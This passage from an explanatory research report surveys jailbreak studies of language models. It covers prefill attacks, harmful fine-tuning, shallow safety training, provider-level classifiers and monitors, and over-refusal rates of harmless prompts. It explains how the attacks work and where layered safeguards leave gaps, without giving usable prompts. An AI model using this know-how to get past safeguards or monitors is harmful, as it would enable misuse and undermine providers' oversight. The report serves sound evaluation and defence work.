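| 1.7 billion | 81.6% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| 4 billion | 98.5% | 59.6% | 9.1% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 99.0% | 46.0% |
| 14 billion | 95.9% | 98.6% | 16.4% |
| 30 billion | 84.6% | 81.9% | 24.0% |
| 32 billion | 96.3% | 96.5% | 17.5% |
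| 235 billion | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |

The smallest models failed badly, but resistance did not improve steadily with size above 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model refused the most disguised questions, but it also refused 12.5% of legitimate ones, compared with 1% for the largest model. Turning on step-by-step reasoning sometimes affected refusals more than size did. It raised refusals of disguised questions from 24% to 93% on the 30-billion-parameter model but lowered them from 17% to 4% on the 32-billion-parameter one.

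Among proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.2% of the disguised questions and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 37.3%. OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-4o mini, refused more than GPT-5 (92.7% against 63.4%), but it also rejected 35% of legitimate questions. Every question was harmless, so the test measures how well a model follows its instructions and is only indirect evidence about safety training, which teaches a model to recognise harm.

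### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ most in the type of attack. Pal used the same fixed templates on every model. HarmBench included many automated attacks, and the JailBound search optimised its prompts separately for each open model. An adaptive attack can find a large model's particular weaknesses, so it can cancel an advantage the model has against fixed templates.

Some attacks also require ability on the model's part. For an attack to succeed, the model must comply and must also understand the request well enough to give a usable answer:

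P(harmful help) = P(model does not refuse) × P(usable answer, given that it does not refuse)

If larger models refuse more attacks but give useful answers more often when they fail to refuse, attacks can succeed most often against medium-sized models. In an invented example, a small model fails to refuse 80% of attacks and answers usefully in 30% of those cases, so 24% of attacks succeed. A medium model with rates of 60% and 80% has a 48% success rate, and a large model with rates of 20% and 95% has a 19% success rate. This could explain the peak that Wu, Wang and colleagues observed, but nobody has shown that it does.

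There is better evidence that lack of ability protects the smallest models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, MobiLlama-1B complied with 64.3% of plain requests but only 8.6% of many-turn attacks. The team also found that the model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks gave the replies least relevant to the harmful request. Yi and colleagues saw the same problem with attacks that used text pictures or languages scarce in training data. Some of the models weakest on plain requests produced meaningless phrases, which the judge counted as harmless.

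The type of attack, newer safety training and the change of hosting are more likely reasons for the disagreement than the range of model sizes. Pal suggests that the range also matters, since HarmBench had few models as small as 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. But in Pal's Qwen2.5 results, the largest fall was between 7 and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range in which Mazeika and colleagues found no effect.

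None of the studies of released model families held safety training constant while changing size. Developers may train each size differently, and they rarely publish the details. Training can easily outweigh size. In Yi and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters complied with 5.9% of plain requests, while the version that DeepSeek had distilled from it complied with 47.4%. Wang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 28.9% for DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, but 6.7% and 1.6% for two models of the same size whose distillation data included reasoning about safety. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

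### Level, order and trend

The level of jailbreak resistance measured in one study does not predict the level measured in another, even when both test the same small model. The table compares results for four models that appear in three of the studies.

| Model | Plain, Yi and colleagues | Plain, Pal | Plain, Wang and colleagues | Templates, Pal | Templates, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
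| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.0% | 16.0% | 21.4% | 65.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.7% | 10.6% | 27.1% | 53.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.9% | 11.8% | 12.9% | 70.8% | 14.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 4.8% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 28.0% |

The studies used different requests, templates and judges. Wang and colleagues' requests cover topics such as political lobbying and financial advice, which models have less reason to refuse, and this may have raised the rates for plain requests. But the same Llama model cannot be both highly vulnerable and highly resistant to templates in general. If a rate from one study does not predict the same model's rate in another, it cannot be used to estimate a frontier model's rate.

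Model rankings carry over better from one test to another, at least when the models differ widely. Pal's twelve models ranked almost identically on the plain and template tests. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with much stronger attacks, covering 33 open models and more than 7 million jailbreak attempts. It reports that tests requiring little compute, such as plain requests, can predict robustness to a set of six attacks.

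Rankings are much less stable among similar models. For the 11 models of 6 to 9 billion parameters in *JailBound*, the rank correlation between attack success before and after the search is only about 0.2. In Yi and colleagues' results, the three Qwen2.5 models rank in reverse order under jailbreaks compared with plain requests. Phi-3.5-mini did far better than Llama-3.2-3B against Pal's templates but worse against those of Wang and colleagues, who turned off random sampling for every model. A simple test can therefore separate very weak models from strong ones, but is a poor way to choose between two models of similar strength.

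The ranking of attacks on small models also only partly matches the ranking on larger ones. Wu, Li and colleagues ran the same eight tests (seven attacks, plus plain requests) on the distilled models and on GPT-4 Turbo. The tests' ranking on the smallest distilled model correlates at about 0.5 with their ranking on the largest and about 0.4 with their ranking on GPT-4 Turbo, though these figures are rough because there were only eight tests. The same attack was strongest on all three models, but human-written templates were the weakest on GPT-4 Turbo and third strongest on the largest distilled model. In Pal's study, the ranking of topics was somewhat more consistent across models. Cybercrime and fraud requests both succeeded more often than misinformation and weapons-related requests on 10 of the 12 models.

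The most consistent trend is that larger models comply with fewer plain harmful requests. Pal found this in Qwen2.5, as did Yi and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues found it in Qwen3 and StableLM. However, Llama-3.2-3B complied with more of these requests than Llama-3.2-1B in two of the three studies that tested both. Jailbreak success shows no general trend with size. Within the same family, it can rise with size for one attack and fall for another, so researchers need to measure the trend separately for each type of attack.

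## What do instruction tuning and safety training change?

Training affects refusal more than size does, as the small Phi-3.5-mini's unusual resistance suggested. Safety training makes a model refuse most direct harmful requests, but in small models it mainly changes the first few words of a reply. A model hundreds of times larger also has this weakness. Fine-tuning on harmful examples removes refusal in both small and large models. The effects of compression and step-by-step reasoning vary even among small models.

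### From base model to assistant

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base and safety-trained versions of two 7-billion-parameter models on 330 harmful requests. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the safety-trained version to none. For Google's Gemma, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%. Both versions of each model are the same size, so training must explain the difference. But the safety-trained versions had also received instruction tuning, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

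*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes Mistral-Instruct as a model that has had only instruction tuning. The researchers deleted weights from several models to reduce harmful continuations of supplied openings. Refusals became more common in the safety-trained models but less common in those without safety training, which suggests that safety training adds something that instruction tuning does not.

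Some base models refuse requests before any instruction tuning or safety training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* notes this in Alibaba's Qwen models. Howe and colleagues point out that larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's pretraining data. That text may include refusals, which could explain the behavior. A recent base model therefore doesn't always show how a model would behave without the influence of safety training.

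### Size with and without safety training

Howe and colleagues tested the effect of model size more systematically than the studies of released chat models could. They mostly used classifiers, which choose between two labels, because a wrong label is easier to identify than a harmful reply. They started from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and ten models from the Pythia family, whose developers trained every size consistently. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained the models for tasks such as detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive and picking the less harmful of two replies. The classifiers had not yet been trained to resist attacks.

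Three attacks each added a short string to the end of the input. One tried random tokens, another built the string one token at a time, and the strongest revised it using the model's gradients. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The team excluded questions that a model already got wrong, to avoid mistaking a small model's lack of ability for a lack of robustness.

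Larger models were often more robust, but not always. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmful replies, but not on spam.

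Only one of Howe and colleagues' tests involved refusal. They attacked the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with harmful requests from StrongREJECT, and the attacks succeeded steadily less often as model size increased. They believe that safety training explains this improvement, but they did not run the same test on versions without it. This test also, unlike the others, required a written reply instead of a label. The improvement may be specific to this attack, since Yi and colleagues found that other jailbreaks became more successful as Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

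The evidence on adversarial training is more direct. In each round, the team attacked the current classifier, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. Five rounds cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, attack success fell below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round required more. The computation for a round grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If a model is ten times larger and needs half as many rounds, its training uses about five times as much computation.

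After training against attack strings at the end of the input, larger models also kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while smaller models kept less. Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate how widely the same training would protect a large one, although no model of any size reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

At any given model size, attackers had the advantage. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than double its previous computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack. That forecast extrapolates from classifiers of up to about 12 billion parameters, so it applies more naturally to the safety classifiers around a frontier model than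 to the model's own refusals.

### Why researchers call safety training shallow

A language model gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the request and on everything written so far. The probability of a whole reply y to a request x is the product of these:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Qi and colleagues measured which of these factors safety training changes. They took harmful requests with complete harmful answers and compared the base and safety-trained models' predictions at each position in the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

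D = Σ p(token) × ln(p(token) ÷ q(token))

Here p is the trained model's probability for a token, q is the base model's, and the sum covers every possible next token. If the two models make identical predictions, D is zero. D was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model continued it much as the base model would.

Safety training can achieve a nearly perfect refusal rate just by making a model likely to open its reply with a refusal. When the team made the base models start their replies with a short apology and refusal, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. In ordinary text, people who begin by declining rarely go on to help, and base models reproduce that pattern.

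Qi and colleagues also explain why safety training tends to change little beyond the opening of a reply. People who write example replies do not naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Later training scores replies that the model itself generates, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, few partly harmful replies are left to penalise.

This leaves a model vulnerable if its reply doesn't start with a refusal. Supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer raised the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%. This weakness helps explain why optimised suffixes work, since the search for them usually aims to make an agreeable opening more likely. It also helps explain why repeated attempts succeed, because random sampling sometimes produces an opening that isn't a refusal.

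A model that keeps writing a harmful answer may still detect the harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the chat template's assistant markers into partly written replies and examined the model's activity there. This activity distinguished harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the replies grew longer. The activity at ordinary words lacked most of this information, which may be why the model kept writing.

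Developers can make safety training deeper. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to several attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding how to respond, and the effects of its training are spread across that assessment. Frontier developers could use such methods, so researchers have to test whether a frontier model's safety training is shallow.

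### The same weakness in much larger models

If Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had shallow safety training, it should refuse direct requests but comply when someone else writes the start of its answer. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the models that Qi and colleagues studied. FAR.AI's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When testers started its answers with the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

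That is a shift of about 11 in log-odds, compared with 1.7 to 2.9 for the jailbreak templates in Pal's study. The small models' results correctly predicted the direction of the effect and that it would be large, but not its level, since their rate of just over 50% was far below Kimi's. The openings, requests and judges also differed between the two studies.

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested the sizes in between, using 50 open models and 23 kinds of opening with five versions of each. They counted a request as a success if any of the 115 attempts produced a harmful answer, and the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. They also made 115 attempts without a supplied opening, so extra attempts alone do not explain the result. However, some models were already weak without a supplied opening,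 such as DeepSeek-R1, which gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests.

Within most model families, size made little difference to vulnerability, though in one Qwen3 family the larger models were more vulnerable. Attack success rates were so close to 100% that a modest benefit from size would be hard to detect.

The choice of opening mattered much more. Across six large models, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, while the best kind of opening succeeded 73.7% of the time. Some kinds worked well only on particular models. Tests on a small model can therefore show that larger models may be vulnerable to this type of attack, but not which version would be most effective.

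These results show that large models share the weakness, but we cannot tell from compliance rates alone whether it has the same internal cause. A large model might continue a supplied opening because it is good at writing consistent text. The risk also depends on whether a provider lets users supply the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic did so for Claude. If a provider withdraws that option, the model may still have the weakness, but attackers would have to exploit it indirectly.

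### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to its weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Its predictions for the first few tokens changed the most, which fits the shallow account.

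Harmful fine-tuning also weakens refusal in larger models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that it raised attack success above 70% on Gemma-2-2B and to 72–79% on Qwen2.5-7B. Refusal also collapsed in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, using the providers' commercial fine-tuning services. The strongest method produced StrongREJECT scores near the maximum of 1, even where the provider screened the training data. Simpler harmful training raised GPT-4o's score only to about 0.35. Most of the OpenAI models kept their general ability after the training. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more vulnerable than the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. Refusal thus broke down in both small and large models, but how much depended on the method and the model.

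Harmless training data has less consistent effects. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes sharp increases in attack success after benign fine-tuning, sometimes after only 100 examples. But in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), training on ordinary benign examples barely changed a model's harmfulness score, which went from 1.01 to 1.00.

An experiment in the same paper suggests why results differ. The researchers rewrote the benign requests into four versions, of which the model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88%. They kept the original harmless answers and the same amount of training. After training, the model's harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Benign fine-tuning seems to damage refusal most when it teaches a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The format of the data may also matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation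 Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics did the most harm.

### Distillation

A student model distilled from a teacher does not necessarily inherit the teacher's refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on benign tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. Researchers also use distillation to make jailbreaks transfer better between models.

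Even distilling safe answers can make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models trained on safe replies from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, became easier to jailbreak, although jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini itself only 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's small flaws or that the students lost the effects of their own safety training. A refusal also shows little of the teacher's reasoning, so a student may copy the wording without learning when to use it.

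Other methods have worked better. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher model so that it refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. The student models learned safer behaviour from it without copying the over-refusal.

The effect of distillation therefore depends on what the student copies. A small model distilled from a frontier model can be much weaker than its teacher at refusing, or better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Even a distilled model's behavior is thus a poor predictor of its teacher's refusal rate.

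### Compression

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting weights or whole layers, and it usually weakens refusal. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that when researchers removed layers from small models of several families, the share of unsafe prompts the models refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%.

Repair training can restore refusal, but the result depends on the training examples. The original Qwen model in these tests refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Repair training that included safety examples restored refusal of both kinds of prompt. A method that used no safety examples left the model refusing 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

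Deleting individual weights can suddenly weaken a model's safety behavior. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 10% or 20% of the weights severely disrupted safety in six models. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, broke down abruptly when researchers removed between 30% and 50% of the weights. Storing the weights at 4 bits preserved refusal better than deleting them did.

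Quantization can increase or decrease refusal, as the opposite results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models showed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderate 4-bit compression sometimes maintained or improved trustworthiness. Evidence from very large models is scarce. Struppek and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking at 4 bits but did not compare them with full-precision copies.

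### Does reasoning strengthen refusal?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could give them time to notice a harmful request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this in four open models of about 7 to 20 billion parameters. They generated 32 replies with reasoning and 32 without for each of 2,500 difficult harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones.

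Reasoning left the majority decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the decision changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant overall, but made OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B refuse more.

The models seemed to decide early whether to refuse. A simple classifier could usually predict whether the final reply would be a refusal using only the model's internal activity at the first reasoning token. Given a random pair of one refusal and one compliant reply, it identified the refusal 84% to 95% of the time. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. Most later passages that appeared to change course had no measurable effect on the outcome.

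Reasoning has made little difference to how often frontier models refuse plain harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 with reasoning on and off. Reasoning changed the share of replies that did not comply by at most 1.5 percentage points, or three requests. Models often refuse plain requests even with reasoning off, so there may have been little room for improvement. The result does not show how reasoning affects these models under a jailbreak.

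Reasoning can help models resist attacks that supply the opening of their output. Struppek and colleagues found that such an attack succeeded on 75% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking and on nearly all requests for the version without reasoning. For the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, generic openings succeeded on only 25% of requests when placed in the reasoning, but on at least 99% when the testers bypassed the reasoning. An opening adapted to the model's way of reasoning succeeded on 92.2%. Several other models wrote detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer, so a judge that read only the answer would have missed those successes.

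Training a model to reason about safety does not reliably help either. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-0.6B to refuse without real reasoning made it reject 83.6% of harmless test prompts. The paper's method, which trains a model on its own safety reasoning, gave a better balance between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. But when Ri and colleagues applied that method to Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 30.9% while over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 44.6%.

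Training on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning from another source lowered harmful compliance from 86.9% to 41.0% on Qwen3-8B but raised it from 26.5% to 71.7% on GPT-OSS-20B. The new examples may have overwritten stronger safety training that GPT-OSS already had. A safety method that works on a weakly defended small model could therefore make a better-defended model less safe.

### Which effects keep their direction?

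Two effects have kept the same direction in every size range tested so far. Supplying the start of an answer makes models more likely to comply, from small open models to one with about 3 trillion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmful examples weakens refusal in both small open models and large commercial ones. The effect of safety training probably also keeps its direction across sizes, but outsiders can't check this in the leading closed models because their developers don't release base versions for comparison.

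Pruning consistently weakens refusal in small models, but nobody has shown this at frontier scale. Benign fine-tuning, distillation, 4-bit compression and reasoning can each affect refusal differently from one small model to another, so a result from one small model does not predict even the direction of the effect on a frontier model.

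## How much do providers differ, and how much of that is the model?

Providers' systems differ so much under attack that they have no single refusal rate for a small model to predict. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading systems and found dozens of universal jailbreaks for one and none for two others. Part of this variation comes from the models and part from the filters, monitors and account rules around them. Most public tests measure both together, so outsiders can only estimate the model's share indirectly.

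### The same attacks on four systems

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The team broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings, claims of authority, encodings and follow-up messages, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) put together another 500. The attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to a system's replies.

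The 360 harmful requests covered five threat domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. An attack counted as universal in a domain if it succeeded on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72.

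| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The table counts an attack if it was universal in at least one domain. The true counts may be higher, because in a sample of 600 replies the automated judge missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified and wrongly marked only 2.3% of the failures as successes.

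Random attacks were a good guide to where Grok and Gemini were weak, but not to how weak they were. Across the ten combinations of these two systems and five domains, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. But 6% of the random attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert attacks.

Plain requests would not have revealed the gap between providers. Timm and colleagues report that, without a jailbreak, every system refused almost every request about chemical and explosive threats. Plain requests could rank the models in Pal's study because those models' compliance rates varied widely.

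The ranking also depends on the domain. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four systems, including Grok. Ten of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer version was about as vulnerable as the older one, or more so, in the other four domains. A provider can therefore strengthen its defences in one domain while the rest stay weak.

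### What the prices mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 figure by dividing what it spent on random attacks against Grok by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at $24 in the cyber domain alone. These costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

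The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If a share p of all possible attacks is universal, the chance that 1,000 random attacks include none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. After 1,000 failures, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks are universal, so an attacker would need to try more than 300 on average to find one. The dollar figure also accounts for the cost of testing each attack.

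This bound depends partly on how many attacks the team tried. More failed attacks would have raised it, even with the same systems. It also doesn't show a difference between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and in biology all four systems have the same bound of $14,200. We can therefore reasonably describe the gap between Grok and the two strongest systems as "more than a hundredfold", but nobody knows its actual size.

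A more elaborate estimate gives different prices for a universal cyber jailbreak: $206 for Grok and $581 for Gemini. It models an attacker who screens each attack cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and gains little from near-duplicates. The order of the systems stayed the same when the team varied the assumptions.

The biggest limitation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that repeatedly query the target to find a weakness, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The results come from two weeks in June and July 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

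### Newer systems and persistent attackers

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company updated in December 2026, includes some of these newer models. Its tests of chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and use single messages and longer conversations. The company collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its test items private. It reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards.

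| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Here, Google's model is two to four times as easy to break as OpenAI's strongest, a much smaller gap than FAR.AI found between earlier models. Google may have improved its safeguards, but the measures also differ. FAR.AI counted only attacks that reached 75% success, which can turn a modest difference in success rates into a large difference in counts. An attack that worked 80% of the time on one system and 70% on another would count only for the first.

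The range is wider when Gray Swan includes more developers. In a late November competition, the break rate per attempt ran from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models fared worst, although the finding is about models acting as autonomous agents.

A skilled attacker can still break a model even when few attempts succeed overall. Gray Swan also reports totals for 26 models, which 4,508 people attacked 5.7 million times. Only 2.8% of attempts succeeded, and about three quarters of the participants never broke a model. The other 1,179 people broke models more than 157,000 times, an average of 133 each.

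In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which are made by the same four companies that FAR.AI tested. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), each chatbot gave the testers a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. Two of the plans involved a bomb and two involved an attack on the electrical grid.

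This is compatible with FAR.AI's result for Claude and GPT because GAO's testers needed only one usable plan from each service, while a universal jailbreak must work on most of the requests in a domain. GAO also tested the services before Claude Fable 5 came out. It assigned the services to the two scenarios at random and concealed which service produced which plan, so its results cannot be used to rank the providers. The results also lack success rates, so they cannot be compared with tests of open models.

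Other testers have reached similar conclusions. Researchers at Cisco, a networking company, got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%, and found that no model was fully resistant (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says his team tested systems from most of the frontier developers and broke every one, although the work had become much harder. The best-defended providers seem to differ from the others mainly in how much effort an attack takes.

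### What surrounds a frontier model

A request to a frontier system passes through several safeguards, and only one of them is the model's own training. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* separates measures built into the model, such as removing dangerous material from its training data, from monitoring and access control, which a company adds when it deploys the model. A provider with a full set of defences would handle a request roughly as follows:

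1. The provider checks the account. It may reserve some abilities for trusted customers or apply stricter rules to accounts that look risky.
2. An input classifier reads the request. It should also read the earlier conversation, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages.
3. The model reads the request and either answers or refuses, depending on its safety training.
4. While the model works, monitors can read its hidden reasoning and measure its internal activity. They may detect a harmful answer even if the model is writing it in code.
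5. An output classifier reads the answer and can block it.
6. Afterwards, the provider can look for suspicious patterns across conversations, suspend the account and fix the weakness.

A test of downloaded weights measures only the third step. Researchers could add their own classifier, but they would then be measuring that classifier, and an attacker with the downloaded model would leave it out. The attacker also has options that a provider can withhold from its users, such as writing the start of the model's answer or retraining the model.

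The last step makes a hosted system's failure rate change over time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company hosting a closed model can apply the fix for every user at once, while the developer of an open model cannot guarantee that users will install an update. An attack that works on a small open model will keep working on any copy that isn't updated.

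Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. This is plausible, but FAR.AI tested each system as a whole and could not switch off individual layers to see what they contributed.

### Separating the model from the service

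Simple arithmetic shows how little a result like FAR.AI's reveals about the model itself. For a given attack, let c be the share of requests the model complies with and m the share of those harmful answers that the other safeguards miss. The attack is universal only if:

c × m ≥ 0.75

Neither share can exceed 1, so an attack can be universal only if both are at least 0.75. If the other safeguards catch 26% of harmful answers under every attack, no attack can be universal, even if the model always complies. Two independent filters that each catch only 15% would be enough, since together they would let through about 72% (0.85 × 0.85). A system with no universal jailbreaks could therefore contain a model that refuses poorly. It could also give harmful help in most cases, because an attack with a 72% success rate does not count as universal.

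The closest thing to a comparison with and without outer safeguards comes from tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, the model alone refused 59% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak for the complete system. Together, these results suggest that the outer safeguards account for much of the system's resistance to jailbreaks.

However, OpenAI and FAR.AI used different attacks. The model could also average 41% compliance without any single attack reaching 75%, in which case it might have passed FAR.AI's test even without the safeguards. Settling this would require running the same attacks with the safeguards on and then off, which outsiders cannot do without the provider's cooperation.

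Biology requests provide stronger evidence that the service can matter more than the model. *RefusalBench* gave identical prompts to 19 frontier models in May 2026, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The provider predicted refusal, but the developer's home jurisdiction did not. Using Anthropic's service multiplied the odds of a refusal by 21, which would raise a refusal rate of 10% to about 70%. That estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 6 to 78, because the test included few models from each provider.

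*RefusalBench* attributes the effect to the way users reach Anthropic's models, not to the models' weights. Its main evidence is that 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals had the same safety-policy reason code. Comparing these refusals with a small open model's would mostly mean comparing one company's filter with another company's safety training.

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 faces the same problem. It combines five tests and covers 56 models. Each model's score averages how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on the refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse, help with self-harm, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so differences in companies' policies on debatable topics should affect it less.

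Artificial Analysis counts refusals by the model separately from blocks by the service. This matters because it tests proprietary models through their developers' services but doesn't test open models that way. In a hypothetical example, a proprietary model and an open model each refuse 80% of harmful requests, and the proprietary service blocks half of the rest. If blocks counted as refusals, the proprietary system would score 90% and the open model 80%, although the two models refuse equally often.

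### How much models differ on their own

Open models tested without outside filters show how much models can differ by themselves. Arena, the company behind the blind-vote ranking, tested 15 of them as agents that could use tools to carry out tasks. It selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times per model in a sandbox with no internet access. Other models judged whether the agent had actually helped.

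On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax. This twelvefold difference probably comes from differences in training, although the models also differ in size and ability. Providers' filters cannot explain it.

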